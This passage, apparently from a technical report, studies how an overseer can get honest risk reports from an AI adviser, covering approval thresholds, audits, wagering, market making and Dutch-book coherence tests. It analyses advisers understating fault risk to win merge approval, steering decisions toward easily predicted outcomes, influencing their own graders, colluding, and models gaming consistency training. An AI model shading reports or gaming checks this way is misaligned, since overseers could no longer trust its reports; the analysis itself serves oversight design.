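Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the company can still make the right decisions if it knows what approval is worth to the adviser. Suppose approval is worth 0.01 and the company wants to merge only changes for which the adviser's credence in a fault is at most 0.25. It should approve only reports of 0.15 or lower. An adviser with a credence of 0.25 would have to understate it by 0.10 to get approval, and would lose exactly what approval is worth by doing so. With a credence of 0.20, the adviser would lose only 0.0025 by reporting 0.15, so it does, and the company merges the change. With a credence of 0.30, it would lose 0.0225, more than approval is worth, so it reports 0.30 and the company blocks the change.

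The next table gives the right bar for other gains.

| Gain from approval | Highest credence that gets approval with the bar at 0.25 | Bar that admits credences up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the gain from approval is above 0.0625, no bar works, because some advisers with credences above 0.25 would still benefit from reporting 0. The company can then approve only reports of 0, and only some of the time. For example, if the gain is 0.25, it should approve a quarter of them, which reduces the expected gain to 0.0625. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because its penalty for reporting zero risk is unlimited if the change turns out to be faulty, so some bar always works.

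The reports themselves are still wrong. Every credence between 0.15 and 0.25 reaches the company as 0.15, and no correction can recover the original value. This matters if the overseer combines the report with its own tests or passes it to another system, but not if the company only merges or blocks changes.

A gentler approval rule would distort the reports less. Suppose the company merges a change with probability 1 − r, where r is the reported risk. With a gain of 0.01, the adviser lowers every report by 0.005 (except those already close to 0), and the company can add this back. But the company would merge about a tenth of the changes with a 0.90 risk and block about a quarter of those with a 0.25 risk. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no linear rule like this gives the best decisions. They also show that an approval rule keeps reports honest only if it ignores them.

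The company can have both honest reports and good decisions if it can penalize the adviser for each approval. In the example, it would subtract 0.01 from the adviser's score for every merged change and put the bar back at 0.25. The adviser would then gain nothing from approval, so it would have no reason to shade its reports. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, the penalty makes the reports honest but doesn't improve the decisions, which were already right with the lower bar. They doubt that an overseer could impose the penalty on an adviser whose rewards someone else has already fixed in training. A developer who trains the adviser could include it in the reward.

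Both remedies require the company to know the gain. If it sets the bar at 0.15 but approval is worth 0.04, it will merge changes with credences up to 0.35. The analysis also covers only a single decision, so it leaves out the possibility that an adviser stays honest to protect its reputation. And it assumes the company scores every report, including those on changes it blocks.

### Blocked changes may have no outcome

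If the company never merges a change, it may never find out whether the change was faulty. Scoring the adviser only on merged changes distorts its reports, even if it gains nothing from approval.

Suppose the adviser earns 1 minus the squared error for each merged change and nothing for a blocked one. If its credence is 0.90 and it reports honestly, the company blocks the change and the adviser earns nothing. If it reports 0.25, it expects to earn 0.49. It therefore does best to get every change merged. If the company instead deducts the squared error and gives no reward, the adviser loses nothing on a blocked change but almost always expects to lose something on a merged one. It then does best to get every change blocked, except those it is certain about. Adding 1 to every score does not affect incentives when every report is scored, but it reverses them here because only reports on merged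 changes are scored.

The company could balance these incentives by paying a flat 0.8125 for each blocked change, which is what an adviser with a credence of 0.25 expects to earn from a merged change if it reports honestly. Advisers with lower credences do better if the company merges the change, and advisers with higher credences do better if it blocks it. But the adviser earns the same for any report above 0.25, so it has no reason to distinguish a risk of 0.30 from one of 0.90, and the company would not know which blocked changes were worth repairing.

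### Giving every action a chance

The problem is worse when the company has to choose between two risky actions. Suppose it can install one of two patches, and the adviser thinks patch A has a 0.60 chance of working and patch B a 0.10 chance. The company installs whichever patch the adviser rates higher and scores only the report on that patch. If the adviser is honest, the company installs A, and the adviser expects to score 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. But if the adviser reports 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, the company installs B, and the adviser expects to score 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The adviser scores higher by steering the company to a patch that will probably fail, because B's result is easier to predict than A's. The false report on A doesn't lower its score, because the company never tests A.

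Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike ensures that the adviser reports honestly. Yiling Chen and co-authors later showed that giving every action some chance of being chosen makes honest reporting optimal again. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes both results.

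To see how this works, suppose the company installs the higher-rated patch with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It then divides the adviser's score by the probability with which it chose that patch. If A has the higher rating, the expected score is

0.9 × (score on A / 0.9) + 0.1 × (score on B / 0.1) = score on A + score on B.

The total is the same if B has the higher rating, so the adviser can't gain by steering the choice. It earns 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 on average by reporting honestly, but 1.37 with the lie about A.

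The drawback is that the company sometimes installs a patch it expects to fail. It can do this less often, but then it has to multiply the scores from those decisions by a larger number. If it takes the worse-looking action once in 1,000 times, it must multiply the score by 1,000, which makes the adviser's reward depend heavily on luck. Even at that rate, if a failure costs $1 million and has a 0.90 chance of happening, the policy costs an average of $900 per decision. The company also has to be willing to take the worse-looking action when the policy selects it. Nobody should take an action that could cause a disaster just to keep an adviser honest, and an adviser that knows the action won't be taken can say anything about it without affecting its reward.

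Randomising also does nothing about an adviser that gains from approval itself. It removes only the incentive to steer the company towards predictable outcomes.

Della Penna lists several alternatives. One is to score the adviser on something the company observes before it decides, such as the results of a standard set of tests. Another is to use two advisers and reward each with its own score minus the other's. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the company to patch B if its rival finds B just as easy to predict. This protection fails if the advisers collude.

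### Random audits and who writes the answer key

For code, the company can often find out whether a blocked change was faulty without merging it. Suppose it blocks 300 changes and has engineers inspect 30 of them, chosen at random. If it multiplies the scores on those 30 by ten, the adviser's expected score is the same as if the engineers had inspected all 300. Random audits can therefore replace random merges, though they take engineers' time.

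The adviser's score now depends on an engineer's verdict, however. If the engineer has read the adviser's report, the adviser may be able to influence its own mark. Della Penna argues that advice should affect the decision but not the answer used to grade the advice, and calculates how much influence of this kind a scoring system can tolerate. An honest report remains the adviser's best choice if

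m > D + 2Lε.

Here m is the smallest expected loss in score from a misleading report when the grading is sound, and D is the most the adviser could gain by changing the decision. L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments. The *leakage* ε is the most by which the probability of a "faulty" verdict can differ from what it would be if the adviser's report had no influence on the grading.

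The factor of 2 arises because an error in the grading can both lower the reward for honesty and raise the reward for lying. Suppose a change has a 0.50 chance of being faulty and the adviser scores 1 if its verdict matches the engineer's. If a slightly biased engineer calls such changes faulty 52 per cent of the time, "faulty" scores 0.52 on average and "sound" scores 0.48. The bias is 0.02, but the adviser gains 0.04 by following it and saying "faulty" rather than "sound", even if the engineer never sees the report.

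In the code-review example, the adviser has only three credences, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90. If the company accepts only these three reports, any lie worsens the adviser's expected score by at least 0.0625, the loss from reporting 0.05 instead of 0.30 or the reverse. With Brier scores between 0 and 1, a gain from approval of 0.01 and a leakage of 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. This is less than 0.0625, so honesty is still best. If the adviser could also report 0.25, a lie could worsen its expected score by as little as 0.0025, and the guarantee would fail. Restricting the adviser to a few widely spaced reports therefore helps, although an adviser with a credence about halfway between two of them could still choose either with little effect on its expected score.

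Paying the adviser more can outweigh its interest in the decision, but it can't make up for leakage. Multiplying all payments by ten raises both m and L tenfold while D stays the same. If the leakage ε is 0.04, 2Lε rises from 0.08 to 0.8 while m rises from 0.0625 to 0.625, so the condition fails however much the company pays.

Random audits can also help. If the company grades a share a of the changes in a way the adviser can't influence, the effective leakage falls to (1 − a)ε. With a leakage of 0.04 and the original payments, the company would need to audit about 35 per cent of the changes this way. It could also reduce the leakage directly by hiding the adviser's report from the engineer. Della Penna warns that when a grader can return many different verdicts, testing it from outside can't establish that its leakage is small, so the developer has to build the limit into the system. If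 the grader is a language model, hiding the adviser's name may not be enough, because such models can recognise their own writing and favour it.

### Advisers that stake their own weight

So far the overseer has decided how much weight to give each adviser. In a *wagering mechanism*, the advisers decide this themselves. Each one reports a probability and stakes an amount on it, and the overseer averages the reports using the stakes as weights. Once the outcome is known, each adviser receives

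wager × (own score − wager-weighted mean score).

Suppose two advisers wager 1 and 3 and then score 0.9 and 0.7. The weighted mean score is (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7)/4 = 0.75. The first adviser receives 1 × (0.9 − 0.75) = 0.15, and the second receives 3 × (0.7 − 0.75) = −0.15. The payouts add up to zero, so the overseer pays nothing. The second adviser had three quarters of the weight and did worse, so it has a reason to wager less on similar questions in future.

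Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, identify two weaknesses in this formula. First, an adviser should stake the maximum allowed if it expects to beat the others and nothing if it expects to do worse, so the stakes show who expects to win but not by how much. Second, the formula guarantees honest reporting only if advisers wouldn't change their minds after seeing each other's reports.

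Their revised payout compares each adviser only with the others and adds a charge that grows with the stake:

wager × (own score − others' mean score − c × wager).

The best stake is now the adviser's expected lead divided by 2c. With c = 0.5, an adviser that expects to lead by 0.2 should stake 0.2, for an expected payout of 0.02. Staking either 0.1 or 0.3 would reduce this to 0.015. However, the payouts no longer add up to zero, so with scores between 0 and 1, the overseer could lose up to 0.5 on each question, no matter how many advisers take part.

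Luo and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to set the model's stakes from its internal state. The next table compares the accuracy of the combined answers with that of three alternatives: equal weights, weights taken from each model's confidence, and weights learned by a central system with access to every model's internal state.

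| Test | Equal | Confidence | Wagers | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical questions, four copies of one model, one copy given a relevant abstract | 71.7% | 79.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Medical exam questions, four different models | 76.5% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| General exam questions, four different models | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The wagers helped most when one copy had information the others lacked. On the general questions, they did no better than Gemma 2 alone, the best single model, which scored 87.2 per cent.

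The results also show why an adviser's confidence can be a poor guide to how much weight it should get. In artificial forecasting problems, evidence often made the one informed copy less certain than the others. With four copies, weighting by confidence left the combined forecast 44 points out of 100 from the correct one, compared with 33 for equal weights and 9 for wagers. With twelve copies, the gap for wagers grew to 24.

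Wagering still leaves the adviser with an incentive to influence the decision. An adviser that should stake 0.2 loses only 0.005 by staking 0.3, and the larger stake gives its report more weight. If approval is worth 0.05 to the adviser, overstaking benefits it when the extra weight raises the chance of approval by more than 10 percentage points. The overseer also can't settle the wagers until it knows the outcome, so blocked changes need audits here too.

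### Market making

*Market making* uses one model to challenge another's estimate. In *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model, the market maker, gives an answer and a probability. A second copy, the trader, argues for whatever would move that probability furthest. The market maker then revises its answer, and the two repeat this until the market maker's last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other or it has given ten judgements.

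The researchers compared the market maker's final answers with its first ones, using 16 models and five sets of questions on facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, depending on the question set. The average change ranged from −1.0 to 2.7 points for OpenAI's models and from −0.9 to 5.0 for the Llama models. One OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, became less accurate on four of the five sets.

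These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from the trader, because the market maker might also have improved by reconsidering its answer several times. The stopping rule is also too loose for many decisions. Fault risks of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 would count as agreement, even though a company that blocks changes with a risk above 0.25 would block the change at 0.35 and merge it at the other two.

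The trader's task is a bigger concern. The trader stakes nothing and loses nothing if its argument is false, so a misleading argument works as well for it as a true one if both move the market maker equally far. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not test deceptive traders. The market maker may not resist misleading arguments well, since Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice moved Gemma much further than it should have.

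### Models that don't maximise their payout

Like the methods for eliciting the overseer's trust, the theorems about bars, audits and wagers assume that the respondent maximises its expected payout, but a trained model may not. In Luo and colleagues' results on the medical exam questions, for example, Gemma 2 and another model, BioMistral, lost points on average, although they could have avoided this by staking nothing.

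The training method for the stakes probably contributed. It rewarded each network for matching the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is never below zero, rather than for maximizing the payout. Suppose a model leads by 0.4 on half of its questions and trails by 0.6 on the other half, and can't tell which are which. It trails by 0.1 on average, so it should stake nothing. But with c = 0.5, the best stakes in hindsight are 0.4 and 0, and the network learns to stake their average, 0.2, which loses an average of 0.04 per question.

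The experiment also couldn't show that the payouts make forecasts honest, because Luo and colleagues didn't train the forecasts. Training them might help, but it can't guarantee honesty in general.

The same objection makes shading less certain, since a model that doesn't respond to payouts won't shade its reports just to gain from approval. But if its training rewarded merged changes, it may have learned to report low risks without calculating what those reports would earn it. The developer should therefore check what the training rewarded as well as what the current rules offer.

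The company can also test for shading directly by having the adviser assess the same changes twice, with the bar at 0.25 and then at 0.15. If the adviser shades, its reports will tend to cluster at or just below the bar. If the cluster moves with the bar, the company can no longer rely on the deference weight it measured before introducing the bar.

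## Testing whether the weights are coherent

Scoring an adviser requires outcomes, which can be slow or expensive to obtain and may not exist for blocked changes. Coherence tests don't need outcomes, because they only compare an overseer's answers with each other. If an overseer gives a change a 0.80 chance of being faulty and a 0.35 chance of being sound, we can tell without running the code that at least one of those numbers is wrong, because they add up to more than 1.

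Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if there is no *Dutch book* against it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. In this case, someone could sell the overseer a ticket on "faulty" for 0.80 and a ticket on "sound" for 0.35, so the overseer would pay 1.15 and get back exactly 1. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem also works in the other direction. If a set of answers allows no Dutch book, no further test of those answers can show that they are incoherent.

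### Credences before and after the report

The central test of a deference weight is the averaging condition. The overseer's credence today must equal the average of the credences it expects to hold after hearing the adviser, weighted by how likely it thinks each report is:

π(q) = Σ π(report r) × π(q | report r).

Someone who expects tomorrow's report to leave them more worried on average already has a reason to be more worried today.

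In the code-review example, suppose the overseer keeps 0.20 as its own figure but promises to copy whatever the adviser reports. It knows that the adviser reports 0.05 for 70 per cent of changes, 0.30 for 15 per cent and 0.90 for 15 per cent. Its expected later credence is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.215.

This is 0.015 more than its current credence, and a bettor can turn the difference into a certain profit:

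1. The overseer sells the bettor a ticket for 0.20 that pays 1 if the change is faulty.
2. For each possible report r, the overseer agrees to buy an identical ticket at a price of r if that report comes. If a different report comes, that bet is off.
3. The overseer buys hedges on which report will come. They pay 0.05 if the report is 0.05, 0.30 if it is 0.30 and 0.90 if it is 0.90. At the overseer's own probabilities, they are worth 0.035, 0.045 and 0.135, so it pays 0.215 for all three.

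Once the report arrives, the overseer has sold one ticket that pays if the change is faulty and bought another, so its net gain or loss is the same whether or not the change is faulty.

| Report | Tickets on a fault | Hedges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.05 − 0.215 = −0.165 | −0.015 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.215 = 0.085 | −0.015 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70 | 0.90 − 0.215 = 0.685 | −0.015 |

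Over 1,000 changes, the overseer is certain to lose 15. A bettor who knows that the overseer will copy the adviser doesn't need the conditional bets and can wait for the report, then sell the overseer a ticket at that price.

### Two ways to repair it

The overseer can remove the Dutch book in either of two ways. It can raise its own figure from 0.20 to 0.215, or it can keep 0.20 and treat a report of 0.90 as 0.80, which lowers the average to 0.035 + 0.045 + 0.12 = 0.20.

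Only the discount is right, but showing this requires the adviser's record. An overseer that instead raised its own figure would be coherent but would still block all 150 changes in the top group.

A coherent overseer can be much further off than that. Suppose it moves to 0.26 when the adviser reports 0.05, to 0.10 when it reports 0.30, and to 0.02 when it reports 0.90. The weighted average is 0.182 + 0.015 + 0.003 = 0.20, so the overseer passes even though it ranks the three groups in reverse order. An overseer can also pass if it trusts a worthless adviser, or if it ignores a good one and stays at 0.20 whatever it hears.

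### How much data the averaging test needs

The developer can run the test by showing the overseer many changes with their reports and averaging its final credences, but would need about 1,600 randomly chosen changes for a gap of 0.015 to reach two standard errors. If the overseer copies this adviser, most of its credences are 0.05 and some are 0.90, so their standard deviation is 0.30. With 1,000 changes, the standard error of the average is 0.0095, and a gap of 0.015 could easily be chance.

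The test needs fewer queries if we ask the overseer for its first estimate and its credence after each of the three reports, then weight those three credences by the probabilities it gives to the reports. Variation in the mix of changes then adds no noise. If the overseer's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 70 repeats of each of the four questions are enough.

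There is another reason the weights should be the overseer's own probabilities. If the adviser reports 0.90 more often than the overseer expected, the overseer's average credence will rise, but this doesn't mean the overseer is inconsistent.

The same problem affects a test by He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, which turns the averaging condition into a regression. It takes a model's credence before and after reasoning on many questions and fits

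change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × first credence.

The slope β₁ should be zero, because a Bayesian can't predict from its current credence which way that credence will move. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive, so models that started by leaning towards a claim tended to lean further towards it. A coherent but underconfident forecaster would also tend to move further in the direction it already leaned as it learned more, so a positive slope doesn't prove incoherence. Still, He et al. found that larger slopes went with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions, so the slope detects something harmful, whatever its cause.

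They tested models' own reasoning and debates between copies of a model, with no adviser. A developer could run the same regression on credences from before and after advice, as long as the initial credences vary. In the code-review example, the initial credences are all 0.20, so only the average change is informative.

### A working list of tests

| Test | What a failure looks like | How to separate it from noise |
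|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The overseer says 0.20 now but expects 0.215 on average after the report | Repeat each question and weight the answers by the overseer's own probabilities |
| Thresholds of total trust | The overseer would let the adviser decide at any stakes, but moves only to 0.80 on hearing "at least 0.90" | Allow a margin around each threshold |
| The same advice in other words | 0.80 after "a 0.90 chance of a fault", 0.65 after "a 0.10 chance that it is sound" | Compare the variation between wordings with the variation between repeats of one wording |
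| The same advice repeated | 0.80 after one copy of the report, 0.98 after two | Put neutral text of the same length in place of the second copy |
| Order of two advisers | The final credence is closer to whichever report came last | Show each pair of reports in both orders and average the differences |
| Complementary questions | 0.80 for "faulty" and 0.35 for "sound" | Repeat both questions and compare the gap with its standard error |

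A coherent overseer can fail the threshold test's inequalities for total trust. An overseer that correctly treats a report of 0.90 as 0.80 fails at the top threshold, but it is inconsistent only if it would also let the adviser decide whatever the stakes. Under a stricter check, an overseer that moves to 0.30 when told "0.30" and to 0.80 when told "0.90" must move to 0.55 when told only "at least 0.30", because the two reports are equally common. Noise matters most where an adviser only just passes. The code-review adviser's report of 0.05 meets its condition exactly, so random variation would push even a perfect overseer's average above 0.05 about half the time.

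*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has a useful design for testing the effect of rewording. It describes a source as "correct" 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, as having that "accuracy rate", or as answering that share of "comparable questions" correctly. Andrews argues that differences between paraphrases should count as violations. This is fair if the wordings are equivalent, but a record on comparable questions is arguably more relevant to the question at hand than a general accuracy rate, so a small difference there might be justified.

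Showing an overseer the same report twice tests whether it double-counts evidence. If the first copy raises the overseer's probability of a fault from 0.20 to 0.80, the odds have grown by a factor of 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. An overseer that counts the second copy as new evidence multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 64:1, or a probability of 0.98, and blocks a change that it should have sent to an engineer. The prompt should make clear that both copies come from the same run, because a second independent check would be new evidence.

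To test for order effects, a developer needs to swap the advisers' positions while keeping their names and reports fixed. Otherwise a preference for one adviser could look like a preference for the last speaker. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) uses this kind of control by moving or relabelling one fixed piece of advice. It also describes an experiment by Ping and colleagues in which invented sources made models more sycophantic when the sources appeared with the question, but less so when they appeared after the model had answered. A developer should therefore also vary whether the advice comes before or after the overseer's first answer.

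For complementary questions, the distance between the answers' sum and 1 can be misleading. Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 1.10, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90. Both sums are off by 0.10, but errors near 0 or 1 usually matter more. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker with a logarithmic score. By its formula, the profit is 0.010 for the first pair of answers and 0.057 for the second. The paper also has a measure that allows for noise. It treats the model as if it had estimated each probability by counting simulated futures, and gives the number of standard deviations between the answers and a consistent set.

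Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks on real forecasting questions, including a yes-or-no version of the averaging condition. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as answering 0.50 and 0.60 to complementary questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, now dated but then one of the best reasoning models, failed the averaging check 45 to 47 per cent of the time, depending on the question set, and the check on complementary questions 52 to 58 per cent of the time. Across the models tested, failures of the averaging check, measured by the trader's profit, were only weakly related to Brier scores, while a check on conditional probabilities was a much better guide to accuracy.

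### The largest guaranteed profit

Individual checks can miss an inconsistency that appears only when several answers are combined. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, search for every possible Dutch book at once. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor stakes bᵢ on each event, with negative numbers for bets against it, and looks for the stakes that give

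the largest value of minⱼ Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

For each set of stakes, the minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome. Profit is linear in the stakes, so linear programming can quickly find the set with the largest minimum. That largest minimum is also the smallest d for which changing each probability by at most d can make them all coherent.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0; 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1; and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. Staking a third of a unit on each event at these odds, for the first two and against the third, earns about 0.011 units whatever happens.

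Their measure gives a smaller figure for the code-review Dutch book because the bettor has to split one unit of stake across four bets. If the overseer gave probabilities of 0.035, 0.045 and 0.135 for a fault together with each report, and 0.20 for a fault overall, the bettor would gain only 0.00375. This is the same inconsistency that produced the loss of 0.015 per ticket.

Andrews and Sarkar used stock returns because the logical relations between the events are known in advance. For each of 100 stock-days in late 2025, they gave models the previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and divided the next day's return into four ranges. They asked for the probability of each of the 14 events built from those ranges, each in a separate session.

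Across the 15 models tested, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.6 and Gemini, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, because 95 per cent of them were identical across five attempts. Averaging the attempts therefore reduced the incoherence only slightly, but asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of it.

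Irrelevant remarks from the person asking made the same model less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The most damaging were an expression of optimism and "my gut says the probability is around 70%" from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. A mention that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning also had a significant effect.

The gut-feeling note is the closest this study comes to testing deference, but its result is the hardest to interpret. The same 70 per cent accompanied every question, so the model saw a guess of 70 per cent for an event in one session and for its opposite in another. A model that gave the guesses some weight would be responding to different evidence in each session, which isn't strictly incoherent, although the guesses deserve almost no weight. The remark about coffee doesn't have this problem.

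### Separate conversations and shared ones

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) also found that models are much more coherent when they can see their other answers. They built Dutch books from forecasting questions to test three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. These rates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per rule, but the difference is large.

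An overseer that reviews each change in a new conversation can't see what it said about the others, so a developer should test it across conversations, even if it does well within one.

Filbry and colleagues then tested whether models update correctly on evidence. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from a series of measurements, given the starting probabilities and the exact chance of each result. The models' answers were far from what Bayes' rule gives when they answered without reasoning, but newer models came close when they reasoned first. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro either approximated too crudely or reported results from simulations it had never run, but it did well once it could run Python code.

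This is encouraging for an overseer that has its adviser's full record, since it could calculate the right credence instead of guessing. But the experiment tested updating on measurements with known error rates, and an adviser's error rates are rarely known.

### Coherence tests that involve a source

Most of these studies tested forecasts in general or updating on evidence, and none applied the averaging condition to an overseer hearing an adviser. The closest tests of deference vary how accurate a source is said to be in the prompt. These tests also don't need outcomes, because the stated accuracy limits which responses are coherent.

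In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a predictor with a stated accuracy picks one of four options on an exam question. A Gemma model and a Qwen model both moved substantially towards the predictor's choice even when its stated accuracy was 25 per cent, which is no better than chance, or 0 per cent, which means the choice must be wrong. They also moved further towards it at 1 per cent than at 5 per cent. If the predictor's errors are spread evenly over the other options, a Bayesian would move away from its choice in both of these cases, and further at 1 per cent. The odds of that choice against each alternative should be divided by about 6 at 5 per cent and by 33 at 1 per cent.

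*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) shows more clearly how Gemma responds to higher stated accuracies. Gemma followed wrong answers 1.3 per cent of the time when the prompt described the source as 20 per cent reliable, 8.8 per cent at 50 and 58.6 per cent at 90. At the same levels, Claude followed them 2.6, 2.1 and 20.3 per cent of the time. Claude's slight dip at 50 per cent is not evidence of incoherence, because the confidence intervals for its first two figures overlap almost completely. The paper claims only that models respond to the stated number. Showing that they respond by the right amount would also require knowing the models' own confidence on each question.

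### Training a model to pass

A computer can calculate a guaranteed profit without knowing any outcomes, so a developer could also use it as a penalty in training. Andrews proposes this but warns against making it the only objective, because a perfectly coherent model can have terrible beliefs.

Experiments by Paleka and colleagues support the warning. They adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They also point out that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without becoming a better forecaster. For example, answering 0.50 to every question passes the averaging, rewording and complementary checks.

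Dragonevskiy (2026) saw this happen when training a small Qwen model with a penalty for the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. The study, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of the four runs collapsed. The collapsed models either gave every claim a probability of 0.50 or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with whether the claims were true. After Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccuracy on claims with known answers, eight of ten runs met the stability criterion. Inconsistency between claims and their negations almost disappeared, and accuracy did not fall.

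Some of the improvement was specific to the training material. In a second model, Phi-3.5, inconsistency rose from almost zero to 0.0052 when the test used a new phrase for "not", but was still 24 times lower than without the penalty. Dragonevskiy also found that a larger Qwen model looked coherent before any training largely because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, and such answers can be perfectly consistent with each other but wrong.

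None of this training involved an adviser. When there is one, an overseer can pass even more easily by ignoring it. An overseer that always answers 0.20 for "faulty" and 0.80 for "sound", whatever the adviser reports, passes every test on the list except the thresholds of total trust. A developer who trains on these tests should therefore also score the overseer's final credences on changes with known outcomes, and keep some wordings and tests out of training.

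## Correcting the weight against a track record

Because a coherent overseer can still misjudge its adviser, the developer also needs outcomes. It can use them to *recalibrate* the adviser's reports, which means looking up how often a fault followed each report in the past and reading future reports accordingly. This takes four steps:

1. Collect past cases with both the adviser's report and the true outcome, including a random sample of blocked changes, which would otherwise have no outcome.
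2. Group the cases by report and, if there are enough of them, by kind of question.
3. Replace each report with the rate of faults in its group.
4. Test the replacements on fresh cases.

In the code-review example, the rates are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80, so only the top report changes. Reading 0.90 as 0.80 lowers the Brier score only slightly, from 0.0903 to 0.0888, but it also removes the losing decision, because the company no longer blocks the top group at stakes of 15 and 85.

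The fourth step is necessary because the third can't worsen the Brier score on the cases that supplied the rates. Within a group, the observed rate always has the lowest total squared error. On fresh cases, 0.80 will score better than 0.90 only if fewer than 85 per cent of the top group are faulty.

An adviser that can report any number between 0 and 1 needs a different grouping, since few of its reports will be identical. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes three methods. *Histogram binning* sorts the reports into ranges with equal numbers of cases and uses the rate in each range. *Isotonic regression* finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the report increases. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth two-parameter curve to the log-odds.

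### How many checked cases it takes

If a share r of n checked cases are faulty, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate is roughly r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). The next table applies this formula to the adviser's reports of 0.90.

| Faulty | Checked | Interval | Excludes 0.90? | Excludes 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 0.66–0.94 | No | No |
| 120 | 150 | 0.74–0.86 | Yes | No |
| 320 | 400 | 0.76–0.84 | Yes | Yes |

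With 150 checked cases, the developer can be confident that 0.90 is too high, but not that the rate is below 0.85, where blocking these changes would lose money. Only 15 per cent of changes get a report of 0.90, so a random sample of all changes would need about 2,700 to include 400 of them. Checking a larger share of the top group, chosen at random within it, takes fewer checks.

The developer can make a correction with less evidence than this. The average squared error of a rate estimated from n cases is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.16/n here, while the squared error of the raw report is 0.10² = 0.01. With more than 16 cases, the estimated rate is therefore closer to the truth on average than the raw report.

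When there are few cases, blending the report with the record is safer. For example, the developer could count the report of 0.90 as 20 imaginary cases, 18 of them faulty. Adding the 24 faults in 30 real cases gives 42 faults in 50 cases, or 0.84. As real cases accumulate, the imaginary ones matter less.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for mathematical questions, where 50 checked examples substantially improved calibration. But that improvement is an average over all of a model's answers. Fifty random code changes would include only seven or eight from the top group, far too few to tell 0.80 from 0.90. The guide to typed-decision models requires at least ten cases per range for histogram binning. That is better seen as a bare minimum, because at a rate of 0.80, ten cases leave a margin of error of about 0.25 either way.

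### One weight or many

The developer also has to decide how finely to group the cases. Narrower groups reduce the bias that comes from mixing cases that behave differently, but they make the rates noisier because each group contains fewer cases.

The broadest option is a single deference weight for all reports. In the code-review example, a weight of 0.88 gives the best Brier score, 0.0890. It turns the reports of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.90 into 0.07, 0.29 and 0.82. This is almost as good as using three separate rates, and it also stops the company from blocking the top group. The single weight slightly distorts two reports that were already right, but the developer has to estimate only one number.

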